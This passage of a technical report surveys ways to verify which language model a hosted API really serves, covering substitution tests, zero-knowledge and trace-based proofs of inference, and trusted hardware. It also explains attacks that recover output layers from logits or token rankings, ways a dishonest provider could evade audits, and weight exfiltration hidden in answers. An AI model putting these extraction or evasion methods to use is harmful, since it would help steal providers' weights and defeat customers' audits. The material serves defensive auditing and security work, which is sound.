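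Cai and colleagues got their strongest software-only signal from the probabilities that some APIs return with each token. But these probabilities vary somewhat with hardware and software, and a provider can stop returning them. When the team compared APIs in March 2025, OpenAI's returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens and Anthropic's returned none. Even a provider that can't recognise benchmark questions could hide its temperature setting, so that a poor score could be blamed on the temperature rather than on a different model.

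*API-TAIL* (October 2026), the test for occasional substitution, needs only the text of the replies. The auditor scores each reply under the claimed model by

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²),

where sₜ is how surprising token t was, Hₜ is how surprising the model would expect it to be, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprise. A reply that the claimed model wrote should usually have a z near 0. An honest provider's undisclosed settings shift the whole batch, so the auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores centre on zero. It then counts the replies that still have a z above 3 and compares the count with a threshold taken from 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B the threshold was 7 out of 200. If 20 of the 200 came from a cheaper model, at least 8 replies would have to stand out.

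On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and two to eight minutes of GPU time. The table gives the chance of detecting a provider that substitutes another model on 10% of requests:

| Claimed model | Replies | Substitute | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Short | Previous release, from another provider | 33% | 62% |
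| Qwen3.8-27B | Long | Previous release, from another provider | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Long | Previous release, from the developer's platform | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Long | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Short | Smaller Gemma 4 model | 89% | 100% |

Under the same calibration, an adapted version of the equality test never detected 10% substitution using 200 requests with short replies. But *API-TAIL* rarely detected the previous release from the developer's own platform in long replies, even at 25% substitution. Services that used 4-bit weights also passed when replies were short. One service that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, so a failed audit does not always mean the provider switched models.

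The study simulated the dishonest providers by mixing replies from two models, and none of them tried to evade the test. A real dishonest provider could score each reply from the cheaper model with the claimed model and discard those with a high z, though the extra work would reduce its savings.

M-large's weights are secret, so an outsider could not use *API-TAIL* on it. The hospital could save M-large's replies to a fixed set of prompts this month and use them as the reference for an equality test next month. A large difference would suggest that something had changed, but the hospital could not tell which model had produced either set.

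## Proving a served answer without handing over the model

The provider of M-large won't give the hospital's auditor a copy of the weights, so the auditor cannot re-run the disputed request. The provider can do the calculation itself and prove that it did so correctly. Schemes for this differ greatly in cost, but most have the same three steps:

1. Before serving anything, the provider publishes a commitment to the model.
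2. With each answer, it sends a commitment to a trace, which is a record of values that the model computed along the way. The provider keeps the trace itself.
3. An auditor later picks a few answers, and the provider opens parts of their traces or proves a statement about them.

As with activation fingerprints, the second step has to come before the third, or the provider could run M-large only for the answers the auditor picks. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, Liu (2026) finds this weakness in SVIP, an earlier scheme that collects its evidence after the answer has gone out. A proof of the whole computation doesn't need the second step, because it starts from the committed weights and the customer's prompt.

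### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a system for proving model outputs, writes the claim to prove as

y = F(W, x, r),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r a random seed that the provider did not choose, and W the weights. The checker sees x, y, r and the commitment to W. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the checker that the provider knows weights that fit both the commitment and the equation, and reveals nothing else about them.

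The provider turns the model's arithmetic into a huge set of equations, and the checker tests them with random numbers. Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication. If the provider claims that C = AB, the checker can draw a random vector v and compare A(Bv) with Cv, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two results almost always differ. Proof systems extend this idea to whole layers and use commitments so that the checker never needs the matrices. They usually derive the random numbers from a hash of what the provider has already committed to, so the provider can produce the proof without waiting for a checker.

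The equations hold modulo a prime number, so a provider could cheat by replacing a value with another that is equal modulo that prime, as 15 and 1 are modulo 7. Solberg's prime is slightly below 2³¹, while one ordinary step in a model can produce a sum of 2²⁹. Sable therefore also has to prove that every value stays within bounds that rule out such a swap.

A proof ties the hospital's answer to a commitment but doesn't show that the committed model is M-large. A provider that committed to M-medium under that name from the start would pass every check. A safety auditor can partly address this by demanding proofs during its own tests, so that its findings apply to a particular commitment. The proof also doesn't show which machine ran the model, or when. Song (2026) replies in *FlashProve-Next* that computing a valid trace afterwards takes at least as much computation as honest service, so a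 provider wouldn't save money by doing so.

### From fifteen minutes to about ninety seconds

In 2024 zkLLM, the leading proof system for language models, took around 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) give that figure in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* and put the usual overhead of such proofs at 1,000 times the original computation or more. In March 2026 they still considered full proofs of large models infeasible.

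Two systems published in November 2026, FlashProve and Sable, bring the overhead below 100 times. Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the proof company StarkWare, and describes it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The FlashProve figures below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and from Solberg's comparison of the two systems.

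| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 per second |
| Overhead | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one core |
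| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| What it checks by default | One token | Every token, the sampling and the stopping rule |

The two overheads have different baselines. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM running the model at 8-bit precision on eight GPUs, and Solberg compared Sable with his own engine for the same integer arithmetic.

Sable's proofs reveal some of the values inside the computation, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. If the example provider proved every answer, it would reach that number in less than three minutes. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for open-weight models.

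FlashProve hides the weights but by default checks only the single token that follows a window of text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard than whether the model ranked that token first. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this made no measurable difference to speed. Solberg points out that FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and that if someone cuts a reply short, the proof still verifies as one for a shorter reply.

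If M-large resembled Llama 4 Maverick and each request filled a 1,024-token window, proving all 10 million daily answers would occupy about 1,080 H100 GPUs and produce 188 terabytes of proofs a day. FlashProve's commitment to the weights takes 39 minutes to compute and covers about 16 million requests, so the provider would need a new one about every day and a half. But proving 300 randomly chosen answers would take one H100 about 47 minutes, so a provider could feasibly prove the answers that auditors select or customers dispute.

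The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol's security properties. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Errors in the program that checks proofs of served answers matter most for customers, since they could let a false proof through. The program that creates those proofs has not been formally verified, and an error there could leak the weights.

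It is worth checking what was measured before relying on other speed claims. *NanoZK* (2026) projects a time of about two minutes for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, based on processor tests of much smaller layers. In August, the consultancy noze found in *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* that outsiders could not re-run the benchmarks for Attestable, another proving system. Measured times without a GPU are much longer than FlashProve's. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens from the largest GPT-2 version tested took almost nine minutes on 32 processor threads.

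### The proof covers an integer version of the model

Both systems prove a version of the model that uses only integers, because ordinary floating-point results depend on the order of the additions. Commercial services run the floating-point version, and the two versions often produce different words. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. At that rate, a 500-token answer would almost never match at every position. According to Ticong, none of 192 stored replies from ordinary inference fully matched FlashProve's integer model.

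An honest provider therefore can't prove an answer this way unless it served the integer version. Serving that version reduces speed and quality. With 32 requests at a time, Sable's integer engine generated text at 79% of the speed of an 8-bit floating-point version. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 8.3% above the original's, compared with 0.7% for the 8-bit version. Scores on standard tests fell by no more than 1.7 percentage points for the two newer models that Solberg tried.

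Song proposes proving random samples of the serving engine's floating-point work without changing the engine. After each answer, the provider commits to a trace of the computation. A hash of the trace selects blocks to check, and the provider proves in zero knowledge that each block is correct to within a known rounding error.

By default, Song's scheme accepts an answer if less than half of the computation, weighted by compute used, is bad. It takes three groups of 105 samples, so a provider with half of one group bad would pass with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁵ per attempt. The probability must be this small because the provider can make new commitments and try again, and Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much compute for proving. The default can detect a complete switch to M-medium, but a provider could replace 49% of the tokens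 in every answer and still pass.

This is an independent researcher's preprint, and its results come mainly from small models. The faster version of the prover took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and Song lists the full zero-knowledge argument for that version as unfinished. The approach deserves attention because it would suit the services that providers already run.

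### IMMACULATE and the distance between logits

*IMMACULATE*, published in February 2026, also keeps the existing serving engine. The provider commits to a high-precision reference version of the model and, with each answer, returns a hash of the logits it used. The auditor poses as a customer, receives an answer, then reveals itself and demands a proof.

The proof recomputes the answer with the reference model, forcing it to follow the tokens that the provider chose. At each position it compares the provider's probabilities pᵢ with the reference probabilities qᵢ, for instance by the total variation distance

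TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

Suppose the provider gave "once", "twice" and "daily" the probabilities 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and the reference gives 0.42, 0.52 and 0.06. The distance is ½(0.08 + 0.07 + 0.01) = 0.08. The distances across the whole answer form the logit distance distribution, which is all the auditor learns about the computation.

Rounding rarely produces a large distance. For LLaMA3-70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of positions with honest 16-bit service, 1.7% with 8-bit service, and 11% when an 8-billion-parameter model was used instead. A 500-token answer would have an average of 0.09, 8.5 and 55 such positions, respectively. The auditor flags an answer if its share of large distances exceeds a preset limit.

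The limits are set to avoid false alarms, so each check misses most cases of quantization. Checks caught 42 to 99% of answers from a substitute model but only 1.3 to 10.3% of those from an 8-bit version. The false-alarm rate of less than 1 in 100,000 is an extrapolation, because no honestly served answer failed in the tests.

In the proposed routine, the auditor makes 3,000 checks a day and tolerates up to three flagged answers. If 10% of answers come from an 8-bit version of the model, the auditor has at least a 30% chance of catching the provider on a given day, and the provider has about a 0.002% chance of going undetected for a month. The routine assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, so it offers little protection against a single targeted substitution.

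The proof also covers the number of tokens billed. This matters when a provider charges for hidden reasoning tokens, which the customer can't count. *IMMACULATE* treats overbilling mathematically as a kind of model substitution and does not test it separately.

In the published algorithm, the provider draws the random seed itself. As in a re-run check, the customer should supply it instead.

### Storing 5 terabytes of traces a day

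A full set of logits has more than 100,000 entries per token. At 2 bytes per entry, the example provider would have to store at least 200 KB per token, or a petabyte a day. *IMMACULATE* reduces this storage by keeping only the positions of the highest-scoring entries. The proof measures the smallest change to the reference logits that would make the stored list correct. If the reference scores are 3.10 for "once" and 3.00 for "twice" and the provider recorded "twice" as the top choice, that change is 0.10.

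According to *IMMACULATE*, about 1 KB per token is then enough even for the largest open models. For the example provider this comes to

5 billion tokens × 1 KB = 5 terabytes a day,

or 250 times the size of the answers. Logging and committing reduced throughput by 0.3 to 1.0% in the tests.

The provider can delete the traces once the period for requesting an audit ends. The hospital might need weeks to notice a bad answer about a drug dose, and the hash in its receipt is useless once the matching trace is deleted. A one-hour period would require about 210 gigabytes of storage at any time, and a 30-day period 150 terabytes. At the drive prices in the estimate by Cankaya and colleagues, 150 terabytes would cost about €2,700, so a provider can't easily justify a short period by the cost of storage.

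Proving costs more than storage. On a processor inside Intel's TDX, each of the prototype's proofs took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request on GPUs. *IMMACULATE* calls the total cost negligible because it assumes a service with so much traffic that audits make up less than 1 in 100,000 requests. For the example provider, 3,000 audits are 3 in 10,000 requests. They would take as long as answering 1.2 to 2.7 million requests, or 12 to 27% of a day's traffic, although the processors for this work are cheaper than GPUs.

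### Opening part of a trace

Three other schemes avoid heavy proofs by showing the auditor part of the trace.

Carrone, Kingston, Puebla and Toscano designed **CommitLLM**, a protocol for open-weight models, at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems with the software company LambdaClass. The provider serves answers from its GPUs as usual and returns a compact receipt with each one. If a customer challenges an answer, the provider reveals the trace of the computation, and the customer checks it on a CPU against the committed weights, configuration and sampling rules. For an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 70B, a routine check takes 1.3 milliseconds per token, or 0.65 seconds for a 500-token answer.

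Recording the traces adds 12 to 14% to the provider's cost of serving each answer, whether or not anyone challenges it. LambdaClass' documentation for *CommitLLM* describes the software as still in development. CommitLLM suits a customer buying Kimi K2 from an outside vendor, because both have the weights, but it does not suit the hospital's dispute over M-large.

**Sampled traces.** In the protocol by Anchuri and colleagues, the provider builds a Merkle tree over all the activations for an answer. The checker then follows a random path back through the network:

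1. It picks one value aⱼ in the output layer.
2. The provider opens aⱼ, the values aᵢ in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights wᵢⱼ between them.
3. The checker confirms that aⱼ = φ( Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ ), where φ is a fixed function.
4. It picks one of the aᵢ at random and repeats the check until it reaches the prompt.

Checking isolated values at random worked badly, because the traces of two models tend to differ only in the later layers. A path always passes through those layers and ends at the prompt, which the provider can't change.

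The time the provider needs to produce a proof falls from minutes to milliseconds, but the guarantee is weaker. Anchuri and colleagues call it "other-model soundness", meaning that the check detects a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the claimed one. The check isn't guaranteed to detect a quantized version. In experiments with image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, substitutes that behaved very differently never passed the check, and several attempts to forge a trace failed. It is still a conjecture that no better forgery exists. Each path also reveals some weights and activations, so M-large's provider would have to add zero-knowledge proofs to hide them and give up some of the speed.

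Storage could also be a problem. Keeping one set of 4,096 values for each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, at 2 bytes per value, takes 262 KB per token, or 1.3 petabytes a day for the example provider. The provider could instead rebuild a trace on demand, but the model would have to run deterministically, because a single rounding difference would change the root of the Merkle tree.

**Feature traces.** Liu's scheme uses a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that re-expresses a model's activations as a few active "features" out of many thousands. For each token, the provider records the 32 strongest features at one published layer. It sends the answer together with the root of a Merkle tree over these records. The auditor opens the records at random positions and compares them with reference values from a public library of 96 test prompts.

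At 6 bytes per feature, the records take 192 bytes per token, or about 1 terabyte a day. Recording added at most 2.1% to the running time with 32 requests at a time, but 18.5% with one. The check rejected all 17 substitutes that Liu tried, including some trained to imitate the real model's features. The models were small, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The check passed all 112 honest runs on the smallest model, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.6%.

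The commitment does not prove that the features came from the computation that produced the answer. As with activation fingerprints, the provider could cheat by using M-medium to write the text and M-large to produce the features. Liu found that this saved only 3% of the running time, but warned that the figure comes from one setup.

| Scheme | Cost while serving | Stored per token | What the auditor sees | What can escape |
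|---|---|---|---|---|
| *IMMACULATE* | 0.3–1.0% of throughput | About 1 KB | A distribution of distances | Rare or targeted substitution |
| CommitLLM | 12–14% | Not published | The opened trace; the weights are already public | Does not apply to secret models |
| Sampled traces | Milliseconds per proof | 262 KB or more for Llama-2-7B | Some weights and activations | Similar models, such as quantized versions |
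| Feature traces | Up to 2.1% in large batches | 192 bytes | Features at one layer | M-large run alongside a substitute |

### Proofs or trusted hardware

Supporters of cryptographic proofs object to TEEs on two grounds. The first is that attestation requires the customer to trust the chip and its maker, as Song argues, whereas a zero-knowledge proof is equally convincing no matter who made or owns the machine.

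Confidential computing on GPUs is a feature of particular Nvidia chips, and *IMMACULATE* also objects that extending it to Google's TPUs or Amazon's own chips would require a costly redesign. A provider that serves its models on TPUs can't adopt GPU attestation by changing its software alone.

Defenders of TEEs can answer that attestation is available today and covers every answer, including one sent to a single hospital. It can also cover filters and routing code, which FlashProve and Sable leave out. *IMMACULATE* puts the slowdown on an H100 at about 20%. Well-tuned servers have since had much smaller slowdowns, and even 20% is far less than an overhead of 41 to 94 times. Schemes that check only a sample avoid that overhead, but they work only if the provider cheats often, acts only to save money and can't recognise the auditor.

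The two camps also overlap. *IMMACULATE* describes its auditing as "without trusted hardware", but its prototype produces the proofs in a TDX enclave, and its procedure for setting the limits also runs in a TEE. The enclave runs on an ordinary processor, so the provider doesn't need confidential GPUs, but the customer still has to trust Intel. Replacing the enclave with a zero-knowledge proof would remove that dependence, but *IMMACULATE* does not measure the overhead.

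For the hospital's dispute, attestation is more practical if an independent company houses the servers. If the provider houses them itself or uses chips without a confidential mode, it should at least commit to its logits with every answer, because it can't do so later. The provider could then prove the disputed answer in an enclave now, or in zero knowledge if the tools mature before it deletes the trace.

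## What hashes, logs and fingerprints reveal about secret weights

A provider that keeps all the records described so far will show some of them to customers, auditors and witnesses, none of whom should learn M-large's weights. A hash reveals almost nothing by itself, but anyone who has it can test a guess about what was hashed. Logits and activations are computed using the weights, so they can reveal parts of the weights even to someone who has no guess to test.

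### What a weight digest gives away

Nobody can recover a terabyte of weights from a 32-byte digest, but someone who already has a file or another digest can check whether it matches.

If a thief offers files for sale as M-large, a buyer can hash them and see whether the result matches the digest in the provider's manifest. This check would help the provider's investigators, but it would also help the thief close the sale. The digest is much less useful for tracing stolen copies in use, because changing one bit of the weights breaks the match.

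Digests also show when two services use the same weights. If a medical model that a start-up presents as its own has the same digest as M-large, everyone can see that the start-up is reselling M-large. Customers may be glad to know this, but the two companies may have agreed to keep it confidential. A new digest on 9 October shows the hospital that the weights changed that day, and rivals can see from such changes how often the provider updates its models.

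Hashing a model's parts separately reveals more than hashing the whole. If the provider publishes a hash for each 1 GB chunk of M-large, anyone can count the 800 hashes and conclude that the model takes up about 800 GB. If the provider built M-large on an open model and kept its tokenizer, the tokenizer's hash will match that of the public file and point to the model's origin.

### Guessing the small fields

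If there are only three possible precisions, a bare hash of "8-bit" can be matched in at most three guesses. Hashing several settings together barely helps. A hash covering 3 precisions, 21 temperatures, 20 values of top-p, 4 levels of reasoning effort and 101 filter thresholds has 509,040 possible inputs, and a computer that tries a million hashes per second could test them all in about half a second.

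A system prompt is too long to guess from nothing, but users sometimes persuade a model to repeat its instructions. A rival with such a text can't be sure the model repeated it correctly. With a bare hash of the real system prompt, the rival could hash the text and check whether the two match.

Each field therefore needs its own secret salt. If one salt covered the whole manifest, the provider would have to disclose that salt when opening a single field to an auditor, who could then guess all the other small fields.

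Unhashed fields can leak information about the model too. The Attested Inference Receipt, for example, includes running time and peak memory use. If the memory figure covers the loaded model, it puts an upper limit on the model's size. The running time for answers of known length roughly indicates the computation per token.

### Hiding the digest behind a salt

To hide the weight digest d, the provider can publish

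C = SHA-256( salt ‖ d )

instead of d. The buyer of stolen files can compute d but not C, so the commitment no longer confirms the theft. It still binds the provider to one set of weights.

If the provider draws a new salt for every manifest, however, outsiders can no longer compare two deployments, because C changes every week whether or not the weights do. The hospital can't tell whether this week's M-large is the same as last week's, and a safety auditor's certificate for one commitment doesn't obviously apply to the next.

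The provider can restore the comparison in two ways. It can reveal both salts to an auditor, who publicly confirms that the digests match, though the public then has to trust the auditor. Or it can publish a zero-knowledge proof that both commitments contain the same digest. This proof covers two short hashes and none of the model's arithmetic, so it is far smaller than a proof that the model produced a given answer. It stays small only if the provider salts the digest, as above. If the provider instead hashed the salt together with the weight files, the proof would have to cover every byte of them.

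A simpler compromise is to keep one secret salt for as long as the weights stay the same. The hospital can then compare commitments to check that the weights haven't changed, but the thief's buyer still can't test the files. For a deployment that has to stay confidential, such as the start-up's, the provider can use a different salt. The provider should store the salts away from the weights, because a thief who copied both could prove that the files were genuine. It should also back up the salts, because it can't open a commitment without the salt.

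### Why full logits disclose the output layer

The last step in a language model multiplies a list of d internal numbers, h, by a matrix W, the output layer, to get one logit for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary:

ℓ = Wh.

The model's hidden dimension, d, is much smaller than v. In Llama 3 70B, d is 8,192 and v is 128,256, so all logit vectors lie in a space of only 8,192 dimensions, even though each has 128,256 entries.

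For example, suppose a model's vocabulary is "once", "twice" and "daily", its hidden dimension is 1, and its output weights W are (2, 1, −1). If the hidden state h is 1, the logits are (2, 1, −1), and if h is 3, they are (6, 3, −3). Every possible logit vector is a multiple of W, so an observer who sees one nonzero logit vector learns W apart from its scale.

For a real model, the observer collects more than d logit vectors and arranges them as the columns of a matrix Q. Singular value decomposition splits Q into independent directions and measures the strength of each. The strength drops sharply after the first d directions, because only rounding errors are left. The observer counts the directions before the drop to find the hidden dimension. Those directions also give WG, the output layer W multiplied by an unknown d × d matrix G.

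Two papers from March 2024 showed that this worked on commercial models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the output layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, up to the unknown matrix, for less than $20. They also found the exact hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole output layer would cost less than $2,000. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently estimated that model's hidden dimension at about 4,096.

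The attackers could not run the model, because they had stolen only its last layer. In Llama 3 70B, that layer holds about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5% of the total. But the layer's shape reveals the hidden dimension, which often indicates a model's overall size, and many providers keep that size secret.

These APIs returned probabilities for only a few top tokens but let customers add a bias to chosen tokens. The attackers used the bias to push other tokens into the top few and rebuilt the full logit vector from many queries. An attacker with a log of full logits could skip this step. If M-large has a hidden dimension of 8,192, the logits for about 17 answers of 500 tokens would be enough to recover its output layer up to the unknown matrix.

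Logits can also reveal the customer's prompt. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) cites research that reconstructed prompts from a model's next-token probabilities. A secret salt on the hospital's request digest would offer little protection if the same log entry contained the logits.

### How APIs and attacks have changed since 2024

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the attack by Carlini and colleagues. By the autumn of 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still returned token probabilities, and only for a few models. But withholding probabilities mainly makes an attack more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues estimated in 2024 that attacking a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $410 with probabilities and $16,384 without them.

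Lists of tokens ranked by probability can leak information about a model's weights, even with the probabilities removed. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) recovered an approximate output layer of Pythia 70M, a small open model, given enough complete rankings. A provider can disclose such rankings unintentionally through its API. If customers can ban tokens, they can request the top token, ban it, and repeat this down the list.

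Shorter lists are safer. For Pythia 70M, lists of roughly 370 to 16,000 tokens could identify the model without revealing its output layer. The team suggests using the hidden dimension as the maximum length. A provider that keeps its hidden dimension secret should choose a different limit, because this one would reveal it.

Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered logits using only the chosen token and the ability to add biases. Earlier attacks recovered the differences between logits but not their absolute level, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Rounding reveals the absolute level because neighbouring numbers in the 32-bit format are twice as far apart just above 32 as just below it. The same tiny bias can therefore be lost to rounding when added to a logit just above 32, but change which of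 two tokens is chosen when added to one just below it.

Once the two tokens are known, the method recovers their exact logits in at most 50 queries, given a known range. It succeeded on all 128 test inputs for a small Qwen model on each of three open-source engines. In a separate experiment, Chen and Gong extracted the whole 512 × 64 output layer of a very small model, again up to an unknown matrix. These demonstrations used public models, and the exact method assumes that the same request always produces the same logits. A provider that adopts deterministic serving to make re-run checks easier would also meet that assumption. In the tests, subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias stopped the absolute level from leaking.

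### Using the same leak to identify a model

The features that leak information about a model also help to identify it. Finlayson and colleagues showed in 2024 that the space containing a model's outputs can be used to identify which model produced a given set of probabilities and to detect updates to the model. They would rather providers treat this access as a useful feature than remove it as a bug.

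Suppose a website claims to host M-large's stolen weights. If M-large's API reveals long enough rankings, an investigator can test the claim by collecting a few and checking whether the alleged output layer could have produced them. The check works because most orderings are impossible for any given model. In the paper's example with 7 tokens and a hidden dimension of 3, only 352 of 5,040 orderings can occur. After one further training step on Pythia 70M, which changed no weight by more than 0.00012, the new model could not produce any of the 100 full rankings tested. Because the test is this sensitive, it can't trace a stolen copy that someone has altered, and neither can a digest.

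Finlayson and colleagues (2025) propose a similar test for disputed answers. Most models normalise their internal numbers just before the output layer, which places every logit vector on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse. A trusted third party that knew the ellipse could check whether a list of probabilities came from the model, without needing the prompt or the rest of the weights. However, the provider would have to entrust the third party with the parameters of the final layers.

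The ellipse is hard to forge because an outsider has to collect many outputs and then fit the ellipse to them. For a model the size of Llama 3 70B, the paper's estimate is about 33.6 million outputs, more than $16 million in API charges, and thousands of years of computation on 64 processors. A log of full logits would supply the outputs, since the example provider generates 33.6 million tokens in under ten minutes. The ellipse would then stay secret only as long as nobody found a faster way to fit it.

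### Activation fingerprints and traces

The accuracy figures for TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR do not measure how much their fingerprints reveal about the weights, so a provider should treat this leakage as unknown until someone has tested it on a model like its own.

There are reasons to expect fingerprints to leak some information about the weights. An observer with the full last-layer activations for many tokens, and the token the model chose each time, could estimate the output layer by regression, finding the weights that best predict the choices from the activations. Fingerprints compress the activations, which makes this harder. The observer can't recover the activations from a single Activation-DiFR fingerprint, and has to work out which activations a TOPLOC fingerprint encodes. But small amounts of information could add up across billions of tokens a day.

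Some fingerprints contain output probabilities. Karvonen and colleagues describe LOGIC, a method that records the 20 highest log-probabilities at sampled positions. These records reveal more than a list of tokens would, but much less than full logits.

Traces can also disclose the architecture. For mixture-of-experts models, *IMMACULATE* includes the choice of experts in the trace along with the choice of tokens. Anyone who could read the traces would learn how many layers have multiple experts, and eventually how many experts there are.

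It is safest for the provider to include only hashes in its receipts and keep the fingerprints and traces private. It can then open them, or prove statements about them, only for the answers that an auditor selects. The provider and auditor can also keep the seed for Activation-DiFR's random matrix secret, so that outsiders can't interpret a leaked fingerprint. With these precautions, the public can't run independent checks because it sees only hashes.

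### Output logs as training data

A company can train its own model to imitate another by using the other model's answers as examples, a process called distillation. The example provider's log would suit this well because it pairs each answer with a real customer's request and grows by about 1.8 trillion output tokens a year. The log would be more valuable if it included full probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each alternative token. If it included reasoning hidden from customers, it would also give an imitator material that it couldn't buy through the API.

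This is another reason to publish only salted hashes and keep the text private. A random audit of 299 answers uses only 0.003% of a day's output, which is far too little to help an imitator much. The auditor can ask for more if the sample looks suspicious.

A small sample can easily miss a single targeted substitution, and the provider could use the risk of distillation as an excuse to refuse further access. Customers should therefore keep the right to have their own disputed requests checked, whatever the sample shows. The customer already has the text of the disputed answer, so checking it gives an imitator nothing new.

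### Test prompts and ownership fingerprints

Auditors also need to keep their prompts secret, because a provider that recognises an audit prompt can reserve M-large for it. Once the auditor in *IMMACULATE* demands a proof, the provider knows which prompt and account are the auditor's. At 3,000 audits a day, the auditor would need more than a million fresh prompts a year and a steady supply of ordinary-looking accounts.

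The prompts also have to resemble normal traffic. The experiments in *IMMACULATE* used questions from three public datasets, including GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems. That was reasonable for measuring detection rates, but a dishonest provider could recognise such questions immediately.

An auditor can publish a salted commitment to its list of prompts before the test and open it afterwards, to show that it chose the prompts in advance and did not search for ones that made the provider look bad. Without the salt, the provider could recognize the test prompts by hashing every incoming request and comparing the results with the published hashes.

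An ownership fingerprint is a secret behaviour that a developer trains into a model to identify copies of it. It is unrelated to activation fingerprints. The developer might train M-large to answer a meaningless string of words with a particular phrase. If a suspected service gives that phrase in reply to the same string, it is probably running M-large or a model derived from it, even if a thief has changed the weights and therefore their digest.

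The test works only while the string is secret. A thief who learns it can block it or train the model not to respond. A rival could also train its own model to give the same reply, which would make the evidence ambiguous. The developer may expose the string by using it, because the suspected service will record the request in its log.

To limit the damage, the developer can train many such pairs into the model and commit to all of them in a Merkle tree before release. With 1,000 pairs, it can reveal one in each dispute, along with 10 hashes, and the unrevealed pairs stay secret. An outside timestamp on the root shows that the developer chose the pairs before the dispute began. If each leaf has its own salt, nobody can test guesses against the disclosed hashes.

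### How re-run checks can protect the weights

Records can also make weights harder to steal. An attacker who controls a server could hide pieces of the model's weights in ordinary-looking answers and have an accomplice collect them as a customer. Re-running the model on recorded requests and comparing the outputs limits this, because hiding data requires choosing tokens the model would not have produced.

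*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, published in November 2025, measured how much data an attacker could still hide without failing such a check. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this was less than 0.5% of the information in the traffic, which would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a 1 TB model through about 1 TB of outgoing traffic a day would then take more than 200 days instead of roughly one, and the model might have lost much of its value by then. The example provider sends out only 20 GB of text a day, so by the same calculation the theft would take about 27 years.

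The false-alarm rate for this result is unclear. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻² (1%), but the list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). If the rate applies to single tokens and the example provider checked all of its output, a 1% rate would mean 50 million false alarms a day, compared with 500,000 at 0.01%.

The guarantee also depends on several trust assumptions:

- The attacker has no other way to get data out, such as timing signals or physical theft of a disk.
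- The checking server and its software are honest.
- An append-only log records every input, output and seed, and no output leaves without a matching input.
- The attacker can't predict or influence which answers the provider will check.

The tests covered only open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. The method detects hidden data but does not stop it, so the provider still has to block suspicious answers or investigate them. The checking server also needs its own copy of the weights, which gives thieves another target, but this server can be much more isolated than the ones that answer customers because it doesn't have to respond quickly.

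The main bound holds even if the accomplice knows the random seed, but the paper's tighter theoretical bounds require the seed to be secret from them. A provider that lets customers choose the seed, so that it can't pick a convenient one, can't rely on the tighter bounds.

Despite these limits, the result gives providers their own reason to keep the log that auditors want. They can use its inputs, outputs and seeds to look for smuggled weights, software bugs and misconfigured servers.

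### What each mitigation costs the auditor

| Artefact | What it can leak | Mitigation | Audit power lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight digest | Whether a copy is genuine, which services share a model, when the weights change | Salted commitment to the digest | Outsiders can't compare deployments without a further proof |
| Hashes of small fields | Precision, sampling defaults, the accuracy of a suspected system prompt | A separate secret salt for each field | Only people who receive the salt can check the field |
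| Full logits | Hidden dimension, output layer up to an unknown matrix, customers' prompts | Keep them with the provider and publish a commitment | Checks depend on the provider's cooperation and on how long it keeps the data |
| Token rankings | An approximate output layer, if the lists are long | Limit each list to the top tokens | Very similar models become harder to tell apart |
| Activation fingerprints | Unknown; possibly information about the output layer | Publish hashes and open selected fingerprints to an auditor | The public can't repeat the check |
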